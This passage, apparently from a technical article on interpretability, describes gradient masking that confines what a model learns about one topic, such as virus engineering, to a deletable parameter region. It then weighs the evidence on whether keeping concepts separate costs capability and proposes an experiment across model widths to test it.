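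where stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but passes no gradient back. If *m* is 1, the weights that produced *h* learn from this text as usual. If *m* is 0, they learn nothing through this output. In both cases *h*′ equals *h*, so the mask has no immediate effect on the model's prediction.

Developers could let texts about engineering viruses update only one region of a model's parameters, and let all other texts update only another. They could later delete the first region and check that the model gets worse at virus engineering but not at anything else. Unlike the concept-removal methods in the previous section, this method determines where the model will store the knowledge before the model learns it.

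The mask separates texts, but a text contains many concepts. Articles about viruses also teach grammar and general biology, so if B relies on A for these, deleting A might damage the model's knowledge of them too. Texts that the developers failed to label could also teach B about viruses. Features within a region can still be in superposition.

Reserving a region for one topic has a cost as well, because the region sits mostly unused if the topic is rare.

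### Does separation have to cost capability?

The argument that keeping concepts separate makes a model's predictions worse is based on superposition. If a model uses overlapping directions to store more useful features than it has dimensions, a model of the same width without overlap has to leave some of them out.

This argument is strong for directions in the residual stream, where overlap is hard to avoid, but weaker for neurons, which can mix features for other reasons. If two features share a neuron by chance while other neurons are free, separating them should reduce performance little or not at all. Architecture also seems to matter, since the neurons in Cammarata's retrained image classifiers became much cleaner without any increase in model size.

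SoLU provides the most direct evidence that keeping concepts separate hurts performance. Discouraging spread-out features made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm restored the performance and apparently some of the hidden features too. But Elhage and colleagues originally added LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, so superposition may explain only part of the recovery. In a 16-layer model, LayerNorm without SoLU also produced about half of the gain in interpretable neurons, so some of the mixing seems to depend on details of the architecture rather than on a shortage of neurons.

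Results from weight-sparse models are harder to interpret, because sparsity restricts more than the overlap between concepts. A neuron for sports might represent a single concept and still need input from hundreds of coordinates, which a sparse model doesn't allow. Some of the lost capability may come from this restriction. The argument also has to specify a fixed width, because results improve in wider models, and a developer may be able to separate concepts by using a larger model instead of accepting a less capable one.

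Steerling's apparently modest trade-off is only weak evidence against the argument, because its concept directions still overlap and it therefore keeps the extra storage that superposition provides.

A better test would be to train models of several widths on the same data, with and without a penalty on overlapping features, and compare their losses. If the penalty raises the loss because the models have too few dimensions, the gap should shrink as they get wider, and rare features should be affected most. If most of the mixing is accidental, the gap should be small at every width. A large gap that remains even in very wide models would suggest that the penalty itself interferes with training.
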